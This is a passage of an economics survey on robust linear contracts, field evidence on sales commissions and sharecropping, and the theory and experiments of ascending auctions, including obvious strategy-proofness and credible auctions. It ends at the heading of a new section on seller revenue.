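The idea that a coin toss can protect against unknown odds goes back to Howard Raiffa's 1961 reply to Daniel Ellsberg. Suppose an urn holds blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions. Someone who bets on blue after heads and on yellow after tails wins half the time whatever the urn contains, provided its contents are independent of the toss. Oechssler and Roomets point out that a person may believe the two are related, with blue unlikely after heads and yellow unlikely after tails. They add that in several experiments few subjects strictly preferred to randomize.

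Other evidence suggests that people differ. Experimenters often ask subjects to make several choices and then pay them for one picked at random. This random selection could act as a hedge. *Randomize at your own Risk* (Baillon, Halevy and Li, 2022) reports that about half of the subjects who disliked unknown odds treated their choices as a single problem, as such a hedge requires, while the other half considered each choice in isolation.

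Randomizing helps the principal only if the agent's technology cannot depend on the result of the draw. If nature chooses the technology after the draw, it can tailor it to the contract drawn. The lottery is then worth no more than the average of its contracts' guarantees, so the best fixed share is again optimal. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that if the uncertainty concerns a physical process, such as which production methods are feasible, a draw made just before the principal offers the contract should not affect that process, so the lottery should have value.

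The same holds if the firm has already hired the agent and does not know what he can do. This is less clear if the firm draws a share before advertising the job, because the share may affect who applies and therefore which technology is available. Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, model a person who believes that nature has settled part of the uncertainty before she moves and will settle the rest afterwards, so randomizing protects her only partly. A principal might hold such a belief if the trade's methods are fixed but the choice of applicant is still open.

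## Other arguments and field evidence for linear pay

Economists have also derived linear contracts from assumptions quite unlike Carroll's. Their models differ in what the principal does not know, what she tries to maximise and which share is optimal. The contracts of sharecroppers, franchisees and salespeople provide a partial check on these theories.

### The sharecropper's half

Hurwicz and Shapiro (1978), in *Incentive Structures Maximizing Residual Gain under Incomplete Information*, studied a landlord who sets a sharecropper's pay without knowing how hard he finds the work. In their model, mentioned earlier, producing $y$ costs the worker $ky^2/2$, and the landlord knows only that $k$ is positive. Paying him half the output guarantees her half the available surplus.

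If the worker keeps a share $\alpha$, he produces $\alpha/k$ and the landlord gains $\alpha(1-\alpha)/k$. The landlord's gain is largest at $\alpha=1/2$ whatever $k$ is, so the half share is the best linear contract for every worker. Some nonlinear contracts do better with particular workers. A landlord who knew $k$ could collect almost all the surplus of $1/(2k)$ by paying the worker just over his cost if he produced $1/k$, and nothing otherwise.

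To see why no other contract secures half the surplus from every worker, let $p(y)$ be the worker's reward for output $y$. Assume that $p$ is smooth, that $p(0)=0$, and that every output is the best choice for some worker. A worker who chooses $y$ sets his marginal reward equal to his marginal cost, so $p'(y)=ky$. The landlord gets at least half the surplus from him if $y-p(y)\geq 1/(4k)$. Substituting $k=p'(y)/y$ turns this into

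$$p'(y)\left(1-\frac{p(y)}{y}\right)\geq\frac14.$$

Write $s$ for the average share $p(y)/y$. Near zero output, the marginal reward and the average share coincide, so $s(1-s)$ must be at least 1/4, which is possible only if $s=1/2$. At higher outputs, the marginal reward must be at least $1/(4(1-s))$, which is greater than $s$ unless $s=1/2$, so the average share never falls. If it ever rose above a half, it would have to keep rising, by at least a fixed amount each time output doubled, until the landlord had nothing left. She must therefore offer half at every output. In a 1977 draft, Hurwicz and Shapiro extend the proof to contracts with kinks and jumps. They also apply the model to a government that taxes output to pay for national defence, where the half share becomes a flat tax of 50 per cent.

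The result depends on what exactly the landlord doesn't know. If she knows an upper or lower limit on $k$, some other contract does at least as well with every worker and better with some. If she knows that cost rises with the cube of output, the best linear contract gives the worker a third. But if she thinks the cost might be quadratic or cubic, with any coefficient, the half share is again the only contract with the best worst-case ratio.

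Carroll's proof uses a 2013 calculation by Sylvain Chassang, who also judged contracts by a ratio to the available surplus. Chassang's model covers many periods, as when an investor employs a money manager. Ideally the manager would share in losses as well as gains, but limited liability prevents this. Chassang's contracts instead adjust the manager's pay over time so that his total reward stays close to what the ideal contract would have paid. This works without any assumption about how returns behave. Carroll notes that Chassang showed linear contracts to be optimal in a certain class of environments by calculating a limit on what any contract can achieve, rather than by replacing a nonlinear contract with a better linear one.

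### The same incentives every day

Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, derived linear pay from a standard Bayesian model. The principal knows everything except the agent's effort. The agent works for many periods, and the principal pays him at the end. He dislikes risk, and his risk aversion is constant, meaning that his attitude to a given gamble does not depend on his wealth.

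Suppose a salesman visits one customer a day and either makes a sale or doesn't. For a single day, the principal needs only a base wage and a bonus for a sale. After a good January, the salesman expects more money, but his willingness to take risks hasn't changed, and February's customers are like January's. The best bonus is therefore the same every day, and his total pay is a constant plus the bonus times the number of sales. If several kinds of event can occur, the principal counts how often each kind happens and pays a fixed rate per occurrence for that kind.

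In the continuous-time version, the agent controls the average rate at which output grows, while small random shocks constantly push it up and down. The principal could make pay depend on the whole path of output, but the best contract is linear in the final total. She can find it by solving a one-period problem. Suppose effort $x$ adds $x$ to output and costs $kx^2/2$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and the agent's risk aversion is $r$. At a share of $\alpha$, he chooses $x=\alpha/k$. The share also exposes him to risk that he would pay $r\alpha^2\sigma^2/2$ to avoid, and the principal has to compensate him for it. She therefore maximises

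$$\frac{\alpha}{k}-\frac{\alpha^2}{2k}-\frac{r\alpha^2\sigma^2}{2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \alpha^*=\frac{1}{1+rk\sigma^2}.$$

If $rk\sigma^2=1$, the agent gets half. If the variance of the noise then doubles, his share falls to a third.

Holmström and Milgrom attributed the linearity partly to the many ways in which an agent can respond to a complicated contract. For example, under Mirrlees's scheme, which imposes a huge penalty for output below a very low cutoff, an agent who watches output accumulate can slack off whenever he is safely above the cutoff. Carroll thinks the linearity really comes from the model's stationary structure, since with constant risk aversion the best incentives from any date onwards don't depend on what has already happened.

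Later work shows that the case for linear pay depends on the agent's assumed preferences. *Aggregation and Convexity in the Provision of Dynamic Incentives* (Hemmer, 2017) keeps most of the model's simplicity but gives the agent different preferences, and the best contract then has an additional convex component. But Edmans and Gabaix derive similarly tractable contracts without assuming constant risk aversion, normally distributed noise or continuous time, in a model where the agent observes each period's noise before acting.

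Holmström and Milgrom were not fully satisfied with their own explanation. They wrote that linear rules are probably popular because they are so robust, but suspected that this point "cannot be made effectively in any traditional Bayesian model". Carroll quotes this passage and presents his theorem as an answer.

### Managers who choose as well as work

Peter Diamond considered an agent who exerts effort and then chooses among similarly demanding strategies. In *Managerial Incentives*, a 1995 working paper whose published version appeared in 1998, he argued that choices should often matter more than effort in the design of a manager's pay.

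If the firm only had to motivate effort, the cheapest contract would pay only for the outcome that best indicates effort, as the textbook bonus did in the example with outputs of 0, 1 and 7. But a manager on such a contract will favour strategies that make that outcome likely, even if they earn the firm less on average. Proportional pay leads him to choose the strategy with the highest expected revenue. Moving from proportional pay towards such a bonus saves some of the cost of motivating effort, but distorts his choice of strategy.

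In a firm with profits in the billions, a few million may be enough to motivate a manager, so trimming that pay saves little compared with what a bad choice by the manager could cost the firm. Diamond proves that as the cost of effort shrinks relative to the firm's payoffs, the best contract converges to a linear one. The manager's share of the payoffs also shrinks towards zero.

This argument works only if the manager has enough freedom. If there are four possible outcomes and he can shift their probabilities in only one way, the principal can change his pay schedule in some ways without affecting his choice. She will use those changes to motivate effort more cheaply, and the contract need not approach a linear one. Diamond applies the same reasoning to pay based on how a firm performs relative to its competitors. Such pay protects the manager from bad luck that hits the whole industry.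 But if he can give up some expected profit to change how closely his firm's results follow the industry's, the principal does better in the limit to ignore competitors' results when setting his pay.

Diamond also gets an exactly linear contract from a stronger assumption, that the agent can rearrange the probabilities of different outputs in any way that keeps the average the same. Suppose effort costs him 30 and raises average output from 20 to 80, and output can be 0, 50, 100 or 200. Three contracts that just persuade him to work are:

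| Contract | His chance of the bonus with effort | Without effort | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of output | – | – | 40 |
| Bonus of 100 for an output of 200 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Bonus of 50 for an output of 50 or more | 1 | 0.4 | 50 |

The low threshold is expensive because an idle agent can reach it fairly often by gambling. But the bonus at 200 costs the same as the half share, and Diamond finds many such ties. In Carroll's model, the principal does not know which of these gambles are available to the agent, and this uncertainty can make the linear contract the only optimal one.

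### When only averages are known

Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, proved that a linear contract has the highest guarantee when the principal knows every action the agent has, what each one costs and what it yields on average, but not the probabilities of particular outputs. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* gives a shorter argument. Any contract can be compared with the straight line joining its payments for zero output and for the highest output. If every action produces only those two outputs, the contract and the line pay the agent the same amount on average. The line's average payment depends only on average output, so it stays the same under every other distribution with the same averages, and the line's guarantee is at least as high as the contract's. The principal can then drop any constant payment, which leaves a linear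 contract.

This gives the employer from the first example another reason to avoid her bonus of 3 for an output of 7. If moderate and hard work keep their average outputs of 4 and 6 but produce only 0 or 7, the bonus nets the agent an average of 0.71 from moderate work and 0.57 from hard work, so he chooses moderate work and she keeps an average of 2.29. Giving him half the output induces hard work and earns her an average of 3 under any distributions with those average outputs. The half share is lower than the 58 per cent she should offer if the agent may have actions she doesn't know about.

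Dütting and colleagues also asked how much a principal who does know the distributions loses by using a linear contract. With $n$ actions, the best contract can earn up to $n$ times as much as the best linear one, and no more. Their survey gives a family of examples that approaches this limit. One member, with three actions, looks like this:

| Action | Average output | Cost | Surplus | Share needed to induce it | Principal keeps |
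|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 90% | 1 |
| Costly | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 99% | 1 |

Each step up multiplies output by ten but adds only 0.9 to the surplus, so the agent needs a much larger share of output to take it, and the principal gains nothing. If each action produces its average for certain, the principal can instead pay 97.2 for an output of 100 and nothing otherwise, and keep the entire surplus of 2.8. But if the free action produces 100 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise, it still yields 1 on average, but the agent now takes it in the hope of earning the 97.2, and the principal keeps about 0.03 on average.

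A loss this large can occur only if outputs and costs vary widely and there are many actions. Dütting and colleagues show that if the highest average output is $H$ times the lowest, the best contract earns at most a constant multiple of $\log H$ times what the best linear contract earns. A similar limit holds for costs. Allowing any contract under which pay never falls as output rises may not help much, because the best contract overall can still earn the principal almost $n-1$ times as much as the best contract of this kind.

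*Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts*, from April 2026, extends the guarantee to agents with several tasks. Results on several tasks do not lie along a line, so the proof can no longer use two extreme outputs. Instead, it uses the most that the original contract could pay the agent on average for each combination of average results. At the action where this maximum exceeds the agent's cost by the most, a plane with slopes equal to the agent's marginal costs touches the maximum from above. If the plane is used as the contract, the agent chooses the same action. The two contracts also pay the same under some distribution of results confined to points where the plane meets the original contract. The plane's payoff does not depend on the distribution, so its guarantee is at least as high as the original contract's.

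The paper applies the same method to several principals who share an agent. For any contracts they start with, there are affine contracts that guarantee each principal at least as much. It also considers a team in which every member is essential and the agents themselves know only average output. If any agent's contract is not affine, zero effort by all of them is the only choice that remains an equilibrium under every possible distribution of output.

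It also calculates how much the principal loses by using linear pay in some cases. If the agent's cost of effort is quadratic and the principal's benefit grows with the square root of his effort, she gets 79 per cent of the greatest possible surplus. As her benefit becomes proportional to effort, her share falls towards the one half that Hurwicz and Shapiro's landlord receives.

The models differ most clearly in how they set the agent's share:

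| Model | What the principal does not know, besides effort | What she maximises | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll | Some of the agent's actions | Lowest expected profit | $\sqrt{c/\mathbb{E}[y]}$ with one known action |
| Hurwicz and Shapiro | The coefficient of a quadratic cost | Lowest ratio of profit to surplus | 1/2 |
| Holmström and Milgrom | Nothing | Expected utility | $1/(1+rk\sigma^2)$ |
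| Diamond, with free gambles | Nothing | Expected profit | Cost of effort divided by the output it adds |
| Dütting and colleagues | Distributions around known averages | Lowest expected profit | The best share for those averages |

More noise lowers the agent's share in Holmström and Milgrom's model and doesn't affect it in the others. If the work becomes more costly to the agent, his share rises in Carroll's model, falls in Holmström and Milgrom's, and stays at a half in Hurwicz and Shapiro's. Data on actual shares could in principle help to choose between the models.

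### How common linear pay is

Richard Schmalensee wrote in 1989 that most incentive schemes seen in practice are linear. In 1995, Sugato Bhattacharyya and Francine Lafontaine listed settings in which researchers had found linear rules, including sharecropping, sales commissions, franchising, licensing, legal fees and authors' royalties. None of them counted how many contracts of each type exist. Many of the contracts they had in mind are affine. A franchisee, for example, typically pays an initial fee and then a constant percentage of sales.

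Franchisors may also use linear pay for reasons other than ignorance. Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine proved that a linear contract can be optimal in a standard model when the franchisor and the franchisee must each exert effort that the other cannot see.

Many jobs have no explicit performance pay. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmström and Milgrom argue that rewarding one activity draws effort away from others that are harder to measure. If a haulage firm pays drivers by the mile, for instance, they may neglect the trucks. This may be much of the reason incentive clauses are rarer than single-task models predict. Carroll's theorem applies only where the principal can measure everything she values, so the absence of performance pay elsewhere is not evidence against it.

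Sales jobs are a harder case for the theory, because firms often add quotas, bonuses and commission rates that rise with sales, even though they can measure revenue. Dütting and colleagues write that the only other common type of contract they know of pays nothing for the lowest outcomes and is otherwise similar to a linear contract, but sales pay is often more complicated than that.

### What salespeople do near a threshold

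If bonuses invite gaming, sales should bunch around the dates and totals that determine pay. Paul Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, looked for this in data on American manufacturers. Pay for salespeople and executives often depends on results for the fiscal year, which ends in different months at different firms, so Oyer could separate the effect of the fiscal year from seasonal demand. He found that firms sold more at the end of their fiscal years, and less at the beginning, than seasonal demand would explain. But he observed firms' sales, not individual pay plans, so the pattern may partly reflect other year-end pressures, such as a wish to report good results to investors.

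Ian Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied individual deals at a large business software vendor whose commission rate increased with the amount a salesperson sold in a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent on the first million dollars and 15 per cent on anything above it. A $200,000 deal then earns the salesperson $10,000 in a slow quarter and $30,000 in a good one, so he gains by moving it into the good quarter, even if he has to offer the customer a discount. Larkin found that salespeople did time deals this way and accepted much lower prices when closing in the current quarter paid them more. He estimated that this cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of revenue.

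Like the agent in Carroll's model, these salespeople found actions that raised their pay more than they helped the firm. But the 6 to 8 per cent figure covers only the cost of underpricing. It leaves out the plan's possible benefits, since the commissions may also have attracted strong salespeople or made them work harder. The gaming also doesn't show that the firm didn't know all the actions its salespeople could take. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, the principal knows all of the agent's options and still avoids thresholds, because the agent could time his effort around them.

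In *Effort or Timing* (2008), Thomas Steenburgh used data on individual salespeople at a firm that paid lump-sum bonuses for meeting quotas. He tried to determine whether the bonuses made them work harder or shift the timing of orders, and concluded that they mainly worked harder. Doug Chung, Steenburgh and K. Sudhir reached a similar view in 2014, and found that quarterly bonuses helped weaker salespeople stay on track for their annual quotas. A firm may therefore keep a threshold even though it knows some employees will game it.

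In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics* (2011), Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair study an American contact-lens manufacturer that changed its sales pay plan. They used three years of records on 87 salespeople. The old plan paid commission only on sales between a quota and a ceiling, so salespeople had less reason to work when they were far from the quota or close to the ceiling. The new plan had neither, and the firm's revenue rose by 9 per cent, or about $12 million a year. This is more direct evidence for removing thresholds than a record of salespeople gaming them, though it comes from one firm that changed its whole plan at once. Misra and Nair also predicted the improvement with a model in which the firm knows how its salespeople respond, so the result doesn't show that worst-case reasoning is needed to justify linear pay.

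### Round shares

If principals calculated shares from any of the formulas above except Hurwicz and Shapiro's, we would expect many different numbers, such as 43 or 58 per cent. Actual shares tend to be round numbers. American personal-injury lawyers commonly charge a third of what they recover, and sharecroppers in many countries keep half the crop.

In *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (2001), H. Peyton Young and Mary Burke examined share leases on Illinois farms. Nearly all the leases divided the crop equally, two fifths to three fifths, or one third to two thirds. Leases in the north of the state usually divided it equally, while tenants in the south usually kept the larger share. Soil quality varies considerably between farms within each region, but the shares generally do not vary with it. Young and Burke attribute this uniformity to local custom.

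Hurwicz and Shapiro's result fits the equal splits in the north but not the unequal ones in the south. Carroll's formula could explain why shares differ between regions, if tenants' costs are higher relative to output in one region than in the other. It cannot explain why farms with different soil use the same share, unless landlords round the share or copy their neighbours.

An equal split is easy to write down and explain, and both sides may regard it as fair. These advantages could account for much of linear contracts' popularity even if nobody worried about hidden actions. But they do not clearly favour a share over a fixed rent, which is at least as easy to write down. Many Illinois farmers pay a fixed rent instead.

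## Ascending auctions for a single item

In the clock version of an ascending auction, a displayed price rises steadily, and bidders may leave at any time but cannot return. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which her final rival left. Suppose three bidders value the item at 30, 50 and 80. If each stays until the price reaches her value, the first leaves at 30 and the second at 50, so the third wins and pays 50.

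As in a second-price auction, each bidder has a dominant strategy, here to stay in until the price reaches her value, so she doesn't need beliefs about her rivals. The seller doesn't need a prior either. She starts the price at zero and raises it until one bidder is left, whereas a principal who offers a linear contract has to know at least one productive action to choose the share. The item goes to the bidder who values it most, though another auction might bring in more revenue.

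A second-price auction with sealed bids of 30, 50 and 80 has the same winner and price as an ascending auction among bidders with those values. Yet in a 1987 experiment, John Kagel, Ronald Harstad and Dan Levin found that people bid above their values in the sealed format and came closer to the dominant strategy in an ascending clock auction. They remarked that it is "far from obvious from the sealed bid procedure" that bidding slightly too much is a mistake.

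### Obvious dominance

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned that remark into a definition. Take a strategy $S$ and any alternative $S'$, and find the first point $I$ at which they prescribe different actions. $S$ is obviously dominant if, at every such point,

$$\sup\,u(S'\mid I)\ \leq\ \inf\,u(S\mid I),$$

where the supremum and the infimum run over everything the other players and chance might do. In words, the best result of departing from the strategy is no better than the worst result of following it. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if everyone in it has an obviously dominant strategy.

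When the clock shows 40, the bidder who values the item at 50 gets zero if she leaves. If she stays and plans to leave at 50, at worst she loses the auction and also gets zero. When the clock reaches 50, leaving still gives her zero, and staying can at best win her the item at a price of 50, for a gain of zero. The clock auction therefore passes the test at every price.

In the sealed auction, the bidder makes only one decision. A bid of 60 might win the item for 10, a gain of 40, while a bid of 50 might lose and gain her nothing. The test therefore fails, even though a bid of 50 would also win the item for 10 against the same rival bid. To see that 60 is never better, she has to compare the two bids against each bid her strongest rival might make.

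Li proved that obviously dominant strategies are exactly the ones that a person can recognise as dominant without this kind of case-by-case reasoning. Such a person knows which results each of her bids might lead to, but not how the results of different bids are related. She can't tell a second-price auction from a third-price auction, in which the winner pays the third-highest bid, because in both she either wins and pays no more than her bid, or loses and pays nothing. But in the third-price auction she should not bid her value. If she values the item at 50 and her rivals bid 30 and 80, she can bid 81, win the item for 30 and gain 20.

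When each person either receives an item or doesn't, and money can change hands, Li showed that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a "personal-clock auction", in which each person faces a price that only gets worse for her and decides when to stop. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), this class includes ascending auctions, procurement auctions with a falling price and some hybrids, but only ascending auctions remain under stronger restrictions. If bidders cannot pay one another, obvious strategy-proofness also prevents any group of them from coordinating to make all its members strictly better off.

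### What people do in the laboratory

Li tested the idea in 2015 with 144 subjects at Ohio State University, in fixed groups of four. The subjects bid for money prizes. A prize's value to each subject was a random draw between \$10 and \$110 shared by her group, plus a private adjustment of up to \$20, and she knew only the total. Half the groups played ten rounds of the sealed second-price auction, and the other half played ten rounds of the clock auction.

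Each group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant, to control for people being more familiar with ascending auctions. The highest bidder won only if they beat the second-highest bid by a random amount of up to \$3, and then paid the second-highest bid plus that amount.

Finally, the subjects divided four money prizes in a random order of priority. Some submitted ranked lists in advance, which is strategy-proof but not obviously so. Others picked from the remaining prizes when their turn came, which is obviously strategy-proof.

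| Task and measure of error | Rounds | Sealed bids or lists | Clock or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction: average gap between second-highest bid and second-highest value | 1–5 | \$8.04 | \$3.19 |
| | 6–10 | \$4.99 | \$1.77 |
| Unfamiliar auction: same measure | 1–5 | \$3.99 | \$1.83 |
| | 6–10 | \$3.69 | \$1.29 |
| Prizes: share of games with a wrong outcome | 1–5 | 43% | 8% |
| | 6–10 | 29% | 7% |

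These errors are large, given that a winning bidder could expect a profit of only about \$4 if everyone played the dominant strategy. Errors persisted in a later experiment with stakes twelve times as high, in which 404 subjects divided prizes once. There, 40 per cent of the games in which subjects submitted lists went wrong, compared with 8 per cent of those in which they took turns. Many behavioural theories cannot explain these results because they assume that people understand the rules but misjudge one another, whereas a dominant strategy is best however the others play.

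But Li's clock auction differs from his sealed-bid auction in that subjects watch the price rise, decide as it rises, and see when their rivals leave. Only deciding as the price rises makes the dominant strategy obvious in Li's sense. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch repeated his experiment in Berlin in 2017 and added formats that separate these three features. In one, subjects submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock that removed each bidder when the price reached her bid. The clock doesn't change the available strategies, so this auction is still not obviously strategy-proof.

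Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, reports that the passive clock closed about half the gap between the sealed auction and the full clock auction. Deciding while the price rose closed another 12 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals leave accounted for almost 40 per cent, although a bidder with a private value has no use for that information. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch concluded that people discover dominance from feedback rather than seeing it directly, and that the clock presents this feedback well.

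Zhang suggests instead that the clock leads people to compare neighbouring bids. For a bidder with a value of 50, bids of 55 and 56 give different results only if her strongest rival bids about 55, and then the higher bid wins at a loss. So 55 is better than 56, 54 is better than 55, and so on down to 50. Below 50 the same comparison favours the higher bid. A bidder facing a live clock makes this comparison each time she decides whether to stay one step longer, and the passive clock may draw her attention to it. Zhang concedes that the passive clock can't separate this explanation from learning by feedback, and that the explanation doesn't account for why people overbid more often than they underbid.

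Two of Zhang's examples show that obvious dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a choice to be easy. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10 and receive their own number plus 20 times the other's. Both should pick 10, and it is easy to see why. But the worst result of picking 10 is 10, and the best result of picking 0 is 200, so 10 is not obviously dominant. A Sudoku puzzle has an obviously dominant solution because no other answer wins, but this does not make the solution easier to find. Li had conceded a similar point about multiple-choice mathematics tests.

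The evidence for the clock's advantage over sealed bids is therefore stronger than the evidence for Li's explanation of it. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch reproduced the advantage, and their results suggest that a seller who has to take bids in advance, as many online sellers do, can get much of it by showing bidders a rising price afterwards.

### A seller who might cheat

The discussion so far has assumed that the seller follows her own rules, but in a sealed second-price auction she may be tempted to break them. If the bids are 30, 50 and 80, she can tell the winner that the second-highest bid was 79 and charge that. The winner cannot disprove this without talking to the other bidders. One Connecticut auctioneer admitted that he had charged a trusting mail bidder his full bid on every lot.

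Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, consider a seller who communicates with each bidder privately. She can break the rules as long as what each bidder sees has an innocent explanation. An auction is credible if she can't gain by doing so. The first-price auction, in which the winner pays his own bid, is credible because the winner would notice any other charge. But in this auction a bidder should bid less than his value, by an amount that depends on what he expects the others to bid.

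The seller can abuse an ascending auction by inventing rival bids. Auctioneers call these chandelier bids, and Christie's and Sotheby's may legally make them. Suppose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, the reserve is 50, and the second-to-last bidder leaves at 60. The seller can stop and collect 60, or pretend that someone is still bidding and push the price to 70. The last bidder's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 60 and 100, so she will accept 70 with probability 3/4. Pushing the price up therefore gives the seller an expected 52.5, which is less than the 60 from stopping.

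Without a reserve, if the second-to-last bidder leaves at 20, the seller can collect 20 or invent bids up to 50. Inventing bids sells the item with probability 5/8, for average revenue of 31.25, so she will cheat. Akbarpour and Li prove that an ascending auction is credible if its reserve maximises expected revenue and the bidders' values are drawn independently from the same well-behaved distribution. If the bidders differ in a way she knows about, she may want to hold out for more from a stronger bidder. The credible version then raises the price faster for some bidders than for others.

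This complicates the claim that the ascending auction requires no prior. A seller who sets no reserve doesn't need to know the distribution of bidders' values, but if she has any idea of it, bidders have reason to suspect her of inventing bids. To remove the temptation, she has to set the reserve that a Bayesian seller would choose, though public bidding would also restrain her. Fake bids can cost a bidder money, but a bidder with a private value should still stay in until the price reaches that value, because an invented rival affects the bidder no differently from a real one.

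Akbarpour and Li describe a trilemma for revenue-maximising auctions in which only the winner pays. Such an auction can have at most two of three properties: a single round of sealed bids, dominant strategies for bidders, and credibility. Under their assumptions, the first-price auction lacks dominant strategies, the second-price auction lacks credibility, and the ascending auction takes several rounds. Those rounds make the ascending auction too slow for internet advertising that must be sold in milliseconds.

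The case for the ascending format is stronger when the seller privately knows what the item costs her. In *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025) find that the optimal first-price auction is no longer credible in this case, while an English auction can still achieve the best result credibly.

### Learning from the bidders who leave

With private values, a bidder has nothing to learn from her rivals. With interdependent values, their departures tell her something about the item. In a standard example, which Bergemann and Morris (2009), in *Robust Implementation*, use, each bidder $i$ has a signal $\theta_i$, and the item is worth

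$$v_i=\theta_i+\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\theta_j$$

to her. The number $\gamma$ measures how much the others' information matters. Let the three signals be 30, 50 and 80, and let $\gamma=0.6$.

A bidder now stays in until the price equals what the item would be worth to her if everyone still bidding had her signal. If they all left at that price, she would win and just break even. The bidder with the signal of 30 leaves at 30 + 0.6 × 60 = 66. The others work out her signal from this price and revise their plans. The bidder with the signal of 50 leaves at 50 + 0.6 × (50 + 30) = 98. The last bidder, whose signal is 80, pays 98 for an item worth 80 + 0.6 × (50 + 30) = 128 to her.

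Nobody regrets her decision once all the signals are known. The item was worth 116 to the bidder who left at 98, but the winner would have stayed until 146, so outlasting her would have meant a loss of 30. The plans therefore form an ex post equilibrium, and bidders can follow them without any beliefs about how likely different signals are. Unlike a bidder with a private value, however, each bidder relies on the others to follow the same plan.

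Sealed bids would not work as well here because the bidder with the signal of 80 would have to choose her bid before learning that another bidder's signal is 30. She would therefore need beliefs about that signal. The seller could instead ask bidders for their signals, award the item to the bidder with the highest, and charge her what the item would be worth to her if her signal were the lowest that still wins. That price is again 98, but the seller must know $\gamma$ to calculate it, whereas in the clock auction only the bidders need to know $\gamma$.

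All this requires single crossing, which means that a bidder's signal affects her own value more than anyone else's. In the example, $\gamma$ must be below 1. If it were 2, the item would be worth 240 to the bidder with the highest signal and 290 to the one with the lowest, so an efficient mechanism would have to deny the item to a bidder when her signal rose high enough. But for any price based on her rivals' signals, she would be more willing to pay with a high signal than with a low one, so no efficient mechanism can work. With three or more bidders whose values depend on one another in less symmetric ways, the ascending auction needs further conditions to be efficient.

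### Too many equilibria

Even if a mechanism has an efficient equilibrium, bidders may play a different one. Chung and Ely (2019) point out that efficient mechanisms for interdependent values generally have a vast number of ex post equilibria, most of them inefficient. With private values, a bad equilibrium of a second-price auction depends on dominated bids, which we can reasonably assume people avoid. For example, a single bidder bids enormously and the rest bid zero. With interdependent values, however, a low bid may be sensible for someone who thinks the others are exaggerating.

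The sealed mechanism that asks for signals shows how this happens. Suppose $\gamma=0.6$ and a bidder expects each of her two rivals to overstate by 10. She then expects the price to be too high by 0.6 × 20 = 12, so she should understate by 12. Rivals who expect her and each other to understate by 12 should overstate by 14.4. The errors grow at each step, so rational bidders can justify a wide range of reports. With $\gamma=0.4$, the errors are instead 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, shrinking until only honest reports can be justified. The errors shrink when $\gamma$ is below $1/(I-1)$, where $I$ is the number of bidders. This limit, derived by Bergemann and Morris, is 1/2 with three bidders and 1/10 with eleven, whereas single crossing only requires $\gamma$ to be below 1.

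The open format can help in the range between the two limits. *An Ascending Auction for Interdependent Values* (Bergemann and Morris 2012, first circulated in 2007) studies a mechanism of this kind, adjusted slightly so that honesty is strictly best if the others are honest. When interdependence is strong, rational bidders may still produce several outcomes in the sealed version, or in any other sealed mechanism that allocates the item almost efficiently, even if they know one another's signals. In an ascending version, bidders who know one another's signals and reason ahead can reach only the nearly efficient outcome.

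The theorem makes the strong assumption that bidders know one another's signals. This leaves the seller as the only uninformed party and removes much of what bidders would otherwise learn from drop-out prices. The theorem shows that moving in sequence can settle what bidders expect of one another, but it doesn't show whether this still happens when they are also learning about the item.

### When a signal is more than a number

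The example also assumes that each bidder's information can be summarized by a single number. The buyer in Myerson's painting example may know both her own taste and something about the painting's quality, and of the two, only the quality matters to the other bidders.

Suppose Ann values the painting at $a+q$, where $a$ is her personal taste and $q$ is her information about its quality, and Bob values it at $35+q$. If $a=50$ and $q=20$, it is worth 70 to Ann and 55 to Bob, so Ann should have it. If $a=20$ and $q=50$, it is worth 70 to Ann and 85 to Bob, so Bob should have it. But Ann is willing to pay up to 70 in both cases, so no price will make her buy in the first and decline in the second, unless it is exactly 70 and she happens to break the ties the right way. Even a price of 70 would not separate two such cases if the painting were worth 75 to her in both.

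Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, proved a much broader result. It covers any collective choice in which people have several pieces of information, their values also depend on what others know, and they can make payments. For nearly all ways in which values can depend on information, the only non-random rules that can be implemented in ex post equilibrium are constant ones, which pick the same outcome whatever anyone knows. They showed that any other rule would require everyone to make the same trade-off between pieces of information, for instance between taste and quality, which happens only by coincidence.

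The theorem is less damaging to auctions than it sounds. It allows people to care about every feature of the outcome, including who else gets the item, but bidders often care only about what they get themselves. In that case, a seller could offer the painting to Ann alone, at a fixed price, and ask Bob what he knows about its quality. Bob gains nothing by lying, and whether Ann buys depends on what they both know, so the rule is not constant. Sushil Bikhchandani showed in 2006 that mechanisms more like ordinary auctions also work in ex post equilibrium in such settings. They cannot in general be fully efficient, for the reason Ann's case illustrates.

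Ex post equilibrium requires that a bidder would not want to change her choice after learning everything the others know, but a bidder learns only what the auction reveals, such as the prices at which her rivals left. Jehiel, Meyer-Ter-Vehn and colleagues (2007), in *Posterior Implementation versus Ex-Post Implementation*, use the weaker requirement that strategies be best given only that information, and show by example that the general impossibility need not hold under it.

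## Revenue when the seller does not know the bidders' information

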